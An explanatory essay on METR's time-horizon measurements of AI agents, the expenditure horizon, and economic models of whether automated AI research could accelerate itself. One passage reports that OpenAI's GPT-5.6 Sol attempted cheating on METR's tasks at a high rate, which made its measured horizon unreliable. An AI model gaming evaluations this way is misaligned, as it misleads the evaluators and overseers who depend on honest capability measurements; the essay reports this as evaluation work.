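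METR wants its long tasks to be work that can't be split up and done in parallel, such as debugging a complicated system where each fix reveals the next problem. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

### New tasks, faster trend

The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months. Most of the tasks behind that figure took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges, and models were getting close to the top of the range. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which dropped some flawed tasks, increased the total from 170 to 228, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

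On the new suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same. METR also changed the software that runs its tests, so the new tasks may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4's horizon fell from about five minutes to four, while GPT-5's rose from 137 minutes to about 210. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 6.1 months by the old estimates and every 5.1 months by the new ones.

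Some estimates barely changed. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes on the old task suite, the figure given in the introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the original paper's authors. Its later estimate was 4 hours 53 minutes. The fitting method also affects the estimates. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12.

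The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the revised trend as roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months.

### Where the tasks run out

METR can measure a model's time horizon reliably only if its task suite has enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would be under 15. Weeks later Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the human completion times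 for them are guesses.

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Since May 2026 METR's chart has carried a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that coverage was also thin in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours and METR had just 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

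OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the worst case so far. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same setup, and Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
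| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is 32 months of progress at the original pace of one doubling every seven months, or about 16 months at the recent pace. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on the measured horizons.

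A horizon also depends on how much computation the tester allows. According to METR's review of ways to measure AI agents, the UK AI Security Institute capped its models at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate horizons.

### The November 2026 update

METR's latest attempt to extend the range is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. It keeps the time horizon and adds a capability index, called MCI, and diagnostics for the horizon itself. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

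The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from the news outlet The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which matches the forum post's calculation from the January data.

Measuring how long people take gets harder as tasks get longer. To time four people on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for about 670 hours of skilled work to get one data point. Expert estimates are much cheaper, but the more METR relies on them, the more the horizon depends on guesses.

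The models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

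*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents in the company's own research, and with similar internal data from Google. At 80 percent success, Naam puts the best benchmark horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

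Naam converted the 26.7 hours from the Epoch AI index, not from a METR measurement, so it includes any error in that conversion. Ordinary work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil, while at least one person succeeded at most of METR's tasks. Both problems make the gap look bigger than it is, though probably not by a factor of 33. A constant gap of that size would only delay a forecast, by about 18 months at the recent pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This is more serious for forecasters because the real-world trend might have a different slope.

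### Why fewer mistakes mean longer tasks

A simple argument explains why horizons might grow exponentially. Suppose that a task takes *n* steps, that the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. As with an answer whose tokens must all be right, its chance of success is about e^(−*n*ε) when ε is small. Setting this equal to a success rate *q* and solving for *n* gives the longest task that it completes at that rate:

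*n* ≈ −ln(*q*)/ε.

A model that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps and an 80 percent chance of completing one of 22 steps. Halving its error rate doubles both lengths, and the same holds for any other success rate. This fits METR's original finding that the 50 and 80 percent horizons double at almost the same speed, every 212 and 213 days.

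Ord treats success as having a half-life, so a model's chance of completing a task halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. With this constant failure rate, the 50 percent horizon should be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times the 80 percent horizon. In METR's early data, the two horizons are two doublings apart, a factor of about four, which is fairly close for such a simple theory.

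If errors per step fall in proportion to the reducible loss, each doubling of the horizon requires halving that loss, which takes 90 times as much compute, or 2.8 years of growth at the recent pace. METR measured a doubling time of seven months, and later one of less than four. Larger training runs alone therefore explain only a small part of the trend. Kwa and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better reliability, logical reasoning, tool use and ability to adapt to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes breaks an assumption of the formula, because a model that notices and fixes its errors can make many of them and still complete the task.

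METR's data also contradict the assumption that failures are independent accidents. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an even chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64. Many of GPT-5's failures must therefore come from a limitation of the model, such as a missing skill, and in those cases lowering the general error rate or trying again would not help much.

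### Exponential, faster or linear?

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which means exponential growth. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, this fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line fitted to the horizon in hours. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because there is no sign of a slowdown and small changes in the early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

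The AI Futures Project gives weight to faster growth, reasoning that long tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't. Going from one-hour to one-day tasks might require a model to learn how to plan and keep track of its work, but a model that can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills a two-month project needs. Each doubling should then be easier than the last. Also, an AI that could do everything a person can would have no finite horizon, so a chart of horizons must eventually bend upward if such an AI is possible.

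However, very long tasks may depend on different skills, such as choosing what to work on, and METR's November results suggest that models are weak at these. The recent fast growth may also be temporary. The forum post that calculated tenfold annual growth predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending and can no longer grow from a small base.

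Lewis and others who stress the choice of axis can describe the same history as linear. If a task's difficulty for people grows with the logarithm of its length, the step from one hour to two is as big as the step from one month to two, and a horizon that doubles at regular intervals shows steady progress. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so on their scale a model whose horizon grew from 4 minutes to 15 had hardly improved. Steady exponential growth in horizons would therefore look like a slowdown followed by a recovery when plotted in difficulty.

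Someone who calls the trend linear in difficulty and someone who calls it exponential in hours predict the same date for a one-month horizon, so they disagree only about the label. The AI Futures Project disagrees with both about the trend itself, because it expects doubling times to shrink. The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes a starting horizon of 40 hours, a first doubling time of four months and a working year of 2,000 hours.

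| Each doubling takes | Months to a 3-year horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the last | 21 | 29 |
| The same time | 29 | 50 |
| 10% more time than the last | 40 | 93 |

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10 percent shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. But this path is hard to distinguish early on from one where doublings stay constant or get longer. The first two doublings take 7.6 months if the second is 10 percent shorter, 8 if it is the same length and 8.4 if it is 10 percent longer, and the uncertainty in a single measurement is far larger than these differences. METR's comparison of curves stops at March 2025, before most of the recent speed-up, and a switch from one steady rate to a faster one can look much like the start of hyperbolic growth. Epoch AI's later tests narrowly favored such a switch.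 More data from the same suite won't help much, because METR has the fewest tasks at the top of the range, where the paths separate.

### One upgrade against all earlier progress

Lewis's comparison, in which the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 outweighs everything before it, is a good test of what hours can measure, but uncertainty in the figures weakens it even before considering units. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is only 25 minutes above the 293-minute estimate for Opus 4.5. At tenfold growth a year, a 293-minute horizon should reach about 470 minutes in the roughly two and a half months between the two releases. That is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so the upgrade may have followed the existing trend.

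The same upgrade is a gain of 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 doublings from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5. By this measure it is about a fifth of the progress since GPT-4, which sounds more reasonable. But a logarithmic scale has no zero, so it can't show what share of *all* earlier progress one upgrade represents. The comparison shows that capability is not proportional to hours, and METR doesn't claim that it is. It doesn't show that doublings are equal steps, and METR's curve can't show that either, because it assumes that each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by the same β. Nguyen and Fithian's models drop that assumption, and the flat stretch they found is evidence against it.

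### Long tasks and hard tasks

A task can take a long time because it needs a rare insight, involves a lot of typing, or requires waiting for a program to finish. A single number of hours doesn't distinguish these cases. Nguyen and Fithian tested how much this matters by estimating a separate difficulty for each task. Human time was a good predictor of difficulty for AI overall, but tasks of the same length still varied in difficulty.

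*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the horizon may add little to a plain benchmark score. This is partly right. Nguyen and Fithian's baseline, a version of METR's curve in which all models share the same slope β and differ only in α, predicts held-out results better than METR's original on 11 of 12 measures. In that version, the horizon and the expected score on the suite rank models in the same order. Converting the score to hours makes it easier to interpret and lets people compare results from suites with different mixes of tasks, but it does not reveal strengths and weaknesses that the score would miss.

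Errors in human completion times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two workers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon and leaves the growth rate the same.

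An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR might have recruited stronger people for its hardest tasks, as ErnestScribbler suspects but cannot check without more data. If these people were no faster than average on one-minute tasks but twice as fast on 16-hour ones, the 16-hour tasks would take an average worker 32 hours. There are about ten doublings between one minute and 16 hours, so the correction would add an eleventh over the same period and make the true doubling time about 9 percent shorter.

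METR lists other limits on what a horizon means. It times people who, like new hires or freelancers, have never seen the project, so its two-hour task might take someone familiar with the code much less time. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and models did worse on messier tasks in the original study. In follow-up work, models' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. Horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in every job.

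### Comparing people and agents at equal cost

The time horizon also leaves out cost. METR gives each model a token budget large enough that more tokens would not help much, then records whether it succeeds. The result does not show whether a person would have done the task for less money. Fixed budgets also work poorly for models whose results keep improving with more tokens.

In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed a unit that puts both sides on the same footing, the expenditure horizon. Let *s*_A(*x*) be the score an AI agent achieves after spending *x* dollars, and *s*_H(*x*) the score people achieve with the same money. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as people:

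the largest *x* for which *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*).

The agent usually wins on a small budget because it works quickly and cheaply. People tend to catch up as the budget grows, since they keep finding improvements after the agent stops.

METR illustrated the method with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent can find improvements totaling 4 percent for $1,000 and nothing after that. With a budget of $5,000, people would achieve 2 percent and the agent 4 percent. With $10,000, both would achieve 4 percent, so the expenditure horizon is $10,000, and a company with a larger budget should hire people for any improvement beyond 4 percent. The agent's largest saving is $9,000, because it does for $1,000 what would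 cost $10,000 in labor.

The expenditure horizon works better than the time horizon for open-ended problems, where results are a matter of degree. It also includes the cost of experiments, which in AI research can exceed the cost of the agent or the researcher. However, METR points out that it becomes unstable when additional spending improves people's and agents' results at similar rates. In the invented case, if the agent continues past its first 4 percent at $2,600 for each additional 1 percent, slightly more than people's $2,500, the crossing point moves from $10,000 to $235,000. If the agent's price falls by 2 percent, to $2,550, the crossing point moves to $460,000, and at $2,500 there is no crossing. A small change in token prices could therefore cause a large jump in the expenditure horizon without any new ability.

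When agents beat people at every budget, the expenditure horizon has no finite value. For such cases, METR suggests a simpler ratio, the amount people would have to spend to match the agent's score divided by the amount the agent spent. This ratio still works as long as people could reach that score at some price.

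## Researcher-years and research speed-ups

METR's expenditure horizon compares people and agents in dollars. Forecasters who ask what will happen once AI systems do most AI research usually measure labor in researcher-years instead, and add the work of people and AI systems into one total.

AI systems could add an enormous number of researcher-years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens is a day's work for a researcher, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes AI systems with expert skills that cost no more to run than current ones. Twenty million is thousands of times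 the number of researchers at leading AI companies. Research wouldn't necessarily go thousands of times faster, though, because headcount, speed and skill aren't interchangeable, and a total in researcher-years treats them as if they were.

### More, faster and better

A company with more researchers can pursue more ideas at once, but only up to a point. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the cycle. Large teams also duplicate work, and discovering the same algorithm a second time adds almost no value.

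Faster researchers shorten every step of the research cycle. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each designed from the results of the last, and each takes one person a month. Someone who works ten times faster finishes the project in one month instead of ten. If ten people of ordinary speed can divide half the work in each experiment among themselves, each experiment takes 0.55 months and the project takes five and a half. Both arrangements supply the same number of researcher-years per year, but the fast person finishes in less than a fifth of the time.

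In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR distinguishes serial from parallel speed-ups. AI gives a serial speed-up of three if it is as useful as making all researchers three times faster at everything they do, and a parallel speed-up of three if it is as useful as having three times as many researchers. An AI system that thinks ten times faster does not by itself give a serial speed-up of ten, because it still has to wait for its training runs to finish.

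Gains in researcher quality are harder to convert into either kind of speed-up. The usual models represent research effort as a single number, so in them enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Trammell adds that copies of one excellent AI system share its blind spots, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did together.

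*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for a scenario. Greenblatt guesses that a million-fold gain in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. The scenario starts with 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed and ends with 30 million at 120 times human speed. That is a rise from 900,000 to 3.6 billion researcher-years per year, or 4,000-fold. This figure counts extra speed as if it were extra headcount and leaves out the gain in skill.

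### Research that feeds itself

Most forecasts of this feedback borrow a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ.

*A* is the level of software, usually the algorithmic multiplier from effective compute, and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, ten researchers make progress only 3.2 times as fast as one, and it takes a hundred researchers to match one person working ten times faster. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, software's percentage growth rate halves every time the software level doubles, unless research effort rises to compensate.

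Software grows at a steady percentage rate when the growth of research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, which happens when

λ × (growth rate of *R*) = β × (growth rate of *A*).

The ratio λ/β, which forecasters call the returns to research, therefore equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. Forecasters can estimate it from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

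Now suppose that AI systems do the research, so better software supplies more labor. If research effort is proportional to *A*^*m*, the growth rate of software is proportional to

*A*^(*m*λ − β).

Progress speeds up by itself if this exponent is positive, meaning *m*λ/β is greater than 1. If *m*λ/β is less than 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and *m* = 1, in which each doubling of software takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes more than ten times faster after about 17 months, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. If *m* were 0.5, with the same λ and β, each doubling would take 24 percent longer than the last.

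The assumption that *m* is 1 is well justified for improvements in inference efficiency. If an AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues call the assumption potentially questionable for improvements in training efficiency, which give a company better AI researchers rather than more of them.

In Greenblatt's estimate, a million-fold gain in software produces a 4,000-fold rise in labor, which gives an *m* of 0.6. With the λ and β above, the product is 0.83, and the loop fizzles out. The gain in skill would have to be worth about a fivefold increase in headcount for the product to reach 1, and a 250-fold increase for *m* to reach 1. Greenblatt describes the gain only as "significantly more capable".

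### Measuring software differently

Tadepalli notes that the level of technology has no natural units. Nothing in the formula says that *A* has to be the algorithmic multiplier rather than, say, its square. Suppose that one forecaster uses *A* and another uses *B* = *A*^*k*. The second forecaster's software level grows according to

d*B*/dt = *k* × *A*^(*k*−1) × d*A*/dt = *k* × *B*^(1 − β/*k*) × R^λ.

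This is the same formula with β replaced by β/*k*. The constant *k* in front affects the speed but not the test. The returns to research, λ/β, have become *k*λ/β. Research effort was proportional to *A*^*m*, which is the same as *B*^(*m*/*k*), so the labor exponent *m* has become *m*/*k*. The product is

(*m*/*k*) × (*k*λ/β) = *m*λ/β,

exactly as before. The table shows an invented case in which progress does speed up by itself.

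| Software measured as | Returns to research (λ/β) | Labor exponent (*m*) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A* | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| *A* squared | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Square root of *A* | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

The popular test of whether returns to research exceed 1 gives the wrong answer in two of these rows. It is valid only if *m* is 1, but measuring software by the research labor it supplies always makes *m* equal to 1. On Greenblatt's figures, leaving out skill, that measure is *A*^0.6. The returns of about 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example would become 0.83 on this scale, and the test would then be valid.

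*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids the problem by multiplying every link in the loop. It includes AI capability, measured by Epoch AI's capability index, as a link between software and labor. Software has doubled about once for each doubling of research effort, so the returns are about 1. The index rises about 6.5 points for each *e*-fold (about 2.7-fold) gain in software. For the product to exceed 1, each additional index point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. A rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 percent, assuming that Claude gave Anthropic's engineers no speed-up in February 2025 and, by their own account, a fourfold one some 16 index points later. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so on this evidence the loop was not yet sustaining itself. They also expect the gain per point to be rising.

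The result doesn't depend on the size of an index point. On the older Rosetta Stone scale, where one unit is about 24 points, the threshold and the estimated gain per unit would both be about 24 times larger. The same point about the product appears in a footnote in the paper.

Taking the logarithm of *A* is a more drastic change of scale than raising *A* to a power. Exponential growth looks steady on a logarithmic axis, so whether progress is speeding up can still depend on the axis. But if the product is greater than 1, the formula implies that software passes every finite level before some fixed date, and this holds under any order-preserving change of scale. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the product must eventually fall below 1. How far software could improve before then is unknown.

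### What the published estimates measure

Tadepalli collects several published estimates of the returns to research, including one for chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Some of the estimates' ranges are 90 percent intervals and others are 95 percent intervals.

| Software | Central estimate | Range | Estimated by |
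| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Running trained language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Nearly all of the ranges include 1. The estimates also differ in what they count as software and as effort. Only Tadepalli's mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model, where *m* = 1 is a natural assumption, so the same test does not directly apply to the others.

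Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers in each field, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For instance, the Transformer uses residual connections, a technique inspired by computer vision work that a count of language-processing papers would miss. The omission biases the estimate only if the missing work grew at a different rate. If academic research outside the field grew more slowly than research inside it, the true returns are higher than the estimate.

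The count also affects λ. Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 is an average over Ho and Whitfill's three fields. Taken literally, it means that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. A more likely explanation is that papers are a poor measure of research labor, in which case λ also depends partly on the unit used to measure that labor.

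The choice of input matters even more with data from OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill estimate that after late 2022 the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Software improved about threefold a year. The returns to research effort are therefore 1.3 if effort is measured by staff, 0.85 if it is measured by compute, and about 0.96 if it is measured by a mixture with two-thirds of the weight on compute, the weighting they prefer.

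Estimates of software progress are even less certain. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which gives returns of 2.7 when divided by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. The twofold and 50-fold ends of its range give returns of 0.8 and 4.5. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the loop would sustain itself.

Tadepalli's own model is meant to represent skill as well as numbers. It divides AI research into tasks, all of which are needed to some extent, and distinguishes efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already handle, from capability, which is the share of tasks AI can handle. Both have to improve quickly enough for progress to speed up by itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same number of chips over more tasks.

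The central estimates of returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the ranges in the literature, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together.

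The capability estimate has a weakness that the simulations don't capture. It assumes that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. That figure comes from the spread of human completion times across 96 tasks that METR chose for testing AI systems, not as a representative sample of AI research.

### Eight times the code

Another approach is to measure how much AI already speeds up researchers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged (added to the shared codebase) eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note, Kwa asks what this implies about research.

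The simplest version of the argument treats research output as a combination of code and everything else:

output = code^*s* × other work^(1−*s*).

If AI helps only with coding, an eightfold rise in code multiplies output by 8^*s*, where *s* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI tools arrived. Kwa sets *s* at one half, roughly the median of the values that colleagues and others found reasonable, and gets a serial speed-up of 2.8.

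The simple formula assumes that code and other work can replace each other to a certain degree, so Kwa also tried other degrees. The table lists this as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the simple formula, lower if researchers need both in fairly fixed proportions, and higher if more of one can easily make up for less of the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
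| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes because researchers can shift their time between tasks. If they need code and other work in nearly fixed proportions, faster coding frees time for the other work, and code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster. If one can easily replace the other, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same eightfold rise. These effects nearly cancel when output has risen by a factor close to *e*², or 7.4, as it has here.

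The result is much more sensitive to *s*. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the simple formula gives a speed-up of exactly 2, and at 30 percent it gives 1.9. Kwa acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary this number.

The formula also treats a line of code in 2026 as worth as much as a line in 2022, but AI tools may write more lines for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If we divide the eightfold rise by 1.8, the middle of that range, and allow for AI helping less with important code than with routine code, the speed-up falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project, and some may be coding more because it has become fun. Kwa still thinks the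 researcher speed-up at Anthropic is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

Nate Rush, also at METR, commented on a draft that a twofold speed-up was plausible but that Kwa had drawn too strong a conclusion from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives a speed-up of 1.6 under the simple formula. Rush also questioned which people Anthropic's average covers. The disagreement is mostly about how much useful work a merged line of code represents, and Anthropic could help settle it by comparing samples of old and new code.

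Kwa's 2.8 is a serial speed-up. If λ were 0.5, a company would need about eight times as many researchers to get the same benefit, so a headline could report the same evidence as a speed-up of 2.8 or 8. Research also speeds up less than researchers do, because it depends on compute as well. Kwa cites a rough rule from Greenblatt that the pace of research rises with researcher speed to the power of 0.55. By this rule, a researcher speed-up of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research takes a researcher speed-up of about 3.5.

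### When experiments are the bottleneck

Researchers have to test new training methods in experiments, and experiments take chips. If a company had a million AI researchers and the same chips as before, most of the researchers might have nothing useful to run. This is the main objection to the idea that AI labor alone could accelerate progress.

Ho and Whitfill use a simple model in which research effort is compute^*c* × labor^(1−*c*). If a company divides its budget so that another dollar brings the same benefit from either input, *c* equals compute's share of research spending, which they put at about two-thirds. Doubling labor while compute stays fixed then raises research effort by only a third of a doubling. This divides all their estimates of the returns to research by three, and even the highest, 1.89 for language models, falls to 0.63.

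The size of this correction depends on a labor share that nobody has measured well. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labor is higher than the one-third that Ho and Whitfill infer from spending. With an exponent of one-third, Kwa's 2.8-fold researcher speed-up would make research only 1.4 times as fast.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze other values, assuming that AI labor grows in proportion to software. If the elasticity is above 1, labor can easily replace compute, so the fixed supply of chips stops mattering in the long run and progress explodes if λ/β exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because progress would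 then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

One study tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from changes in their relative price, and the result depended on the measure of experimental compute. Labor seemed able to replace compute when the measure was total compute, but the two looked like strong complements when it was the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. If a company's chips and largest training run both grow fivefold a year, its experimental compute also grows fivefold in FLOP, but it can't run any more full-sized trials. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms don't remove this difficulty, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs in the same proportion.

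Which count is right depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work at large scale. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 offer some evidence that they can, since researchers used small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones. But researchers have also found that some methods bring large gains only in large runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers might get better at extrapolating from small runs, or might find approaches that need less compute.

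Some forecasters accept the bottleneck but estimate how far labor could push before it binds. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, which economists might consider reasonable. Research effort is

(½ × compute^(−0.2) + ½ × labor^(−0.2))^(−5),

with equal weights and with today's compute and labor both set to 1. As labor grows without limit, its term vanishes and the result approaches 2^5, or 32. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would therefore make software progress about 30 times faster and no more.

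One reply to Davidson imagines a world with as many chips as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. If Bob set his own labor to 1 and used the same formula, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent AI researchers could never make progress more than about 30 times faster than he does. The ceiling depends on the assumption that labor and compute are in balance today, which would be a remarkable coincidence because compute has been growing much faster than labor. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so against a version in which the scarce input is experiments near the largest scale. Even at a ceiling of 30, a year of progress would take only about 12 days.

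Other forecasts assume an answer to the dispute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the same research formula but make experimental compute the only input. Better software then supplies no research effort, so *m* is zero and progress can't sustain its own acceleration, whatever λ and β are. They state this assumption and say that their results hold only while compute is the main constraint. When they combined the model with OpenAI's spending projections, the predicted arrival of a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success moved from 2029 to 2033. That delay is a reasonable estimate of what a compute slowdown would do if AI labor didn't make up for it, but it isn't evidence about whether AI labor would.

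Trammell describes a limit that would remain even with plenty of chips. Some experiments must wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers need ways to divide work, avoid duplication and combine what they find. Research also improves the tools for doing this. If the tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than software, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve only at an ordinary exponential rate, automating research could raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. The formula's λ is therefore not a constant, because the benefit of doubling a workforce shrinks as the workforce outgrows its tools.

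### What companies could measure

Whether returns to research above 1 imply accelerating progress depends on how software is measured and how much research labor each gain on that measure supplies. Once both are specified, the choice of measure no longer affects the conclusion. Forecasters can still disagree about how much labor better software provides, how much faster research goes when labor grows but the supply of chips doesn't, and how long either relationship would last.

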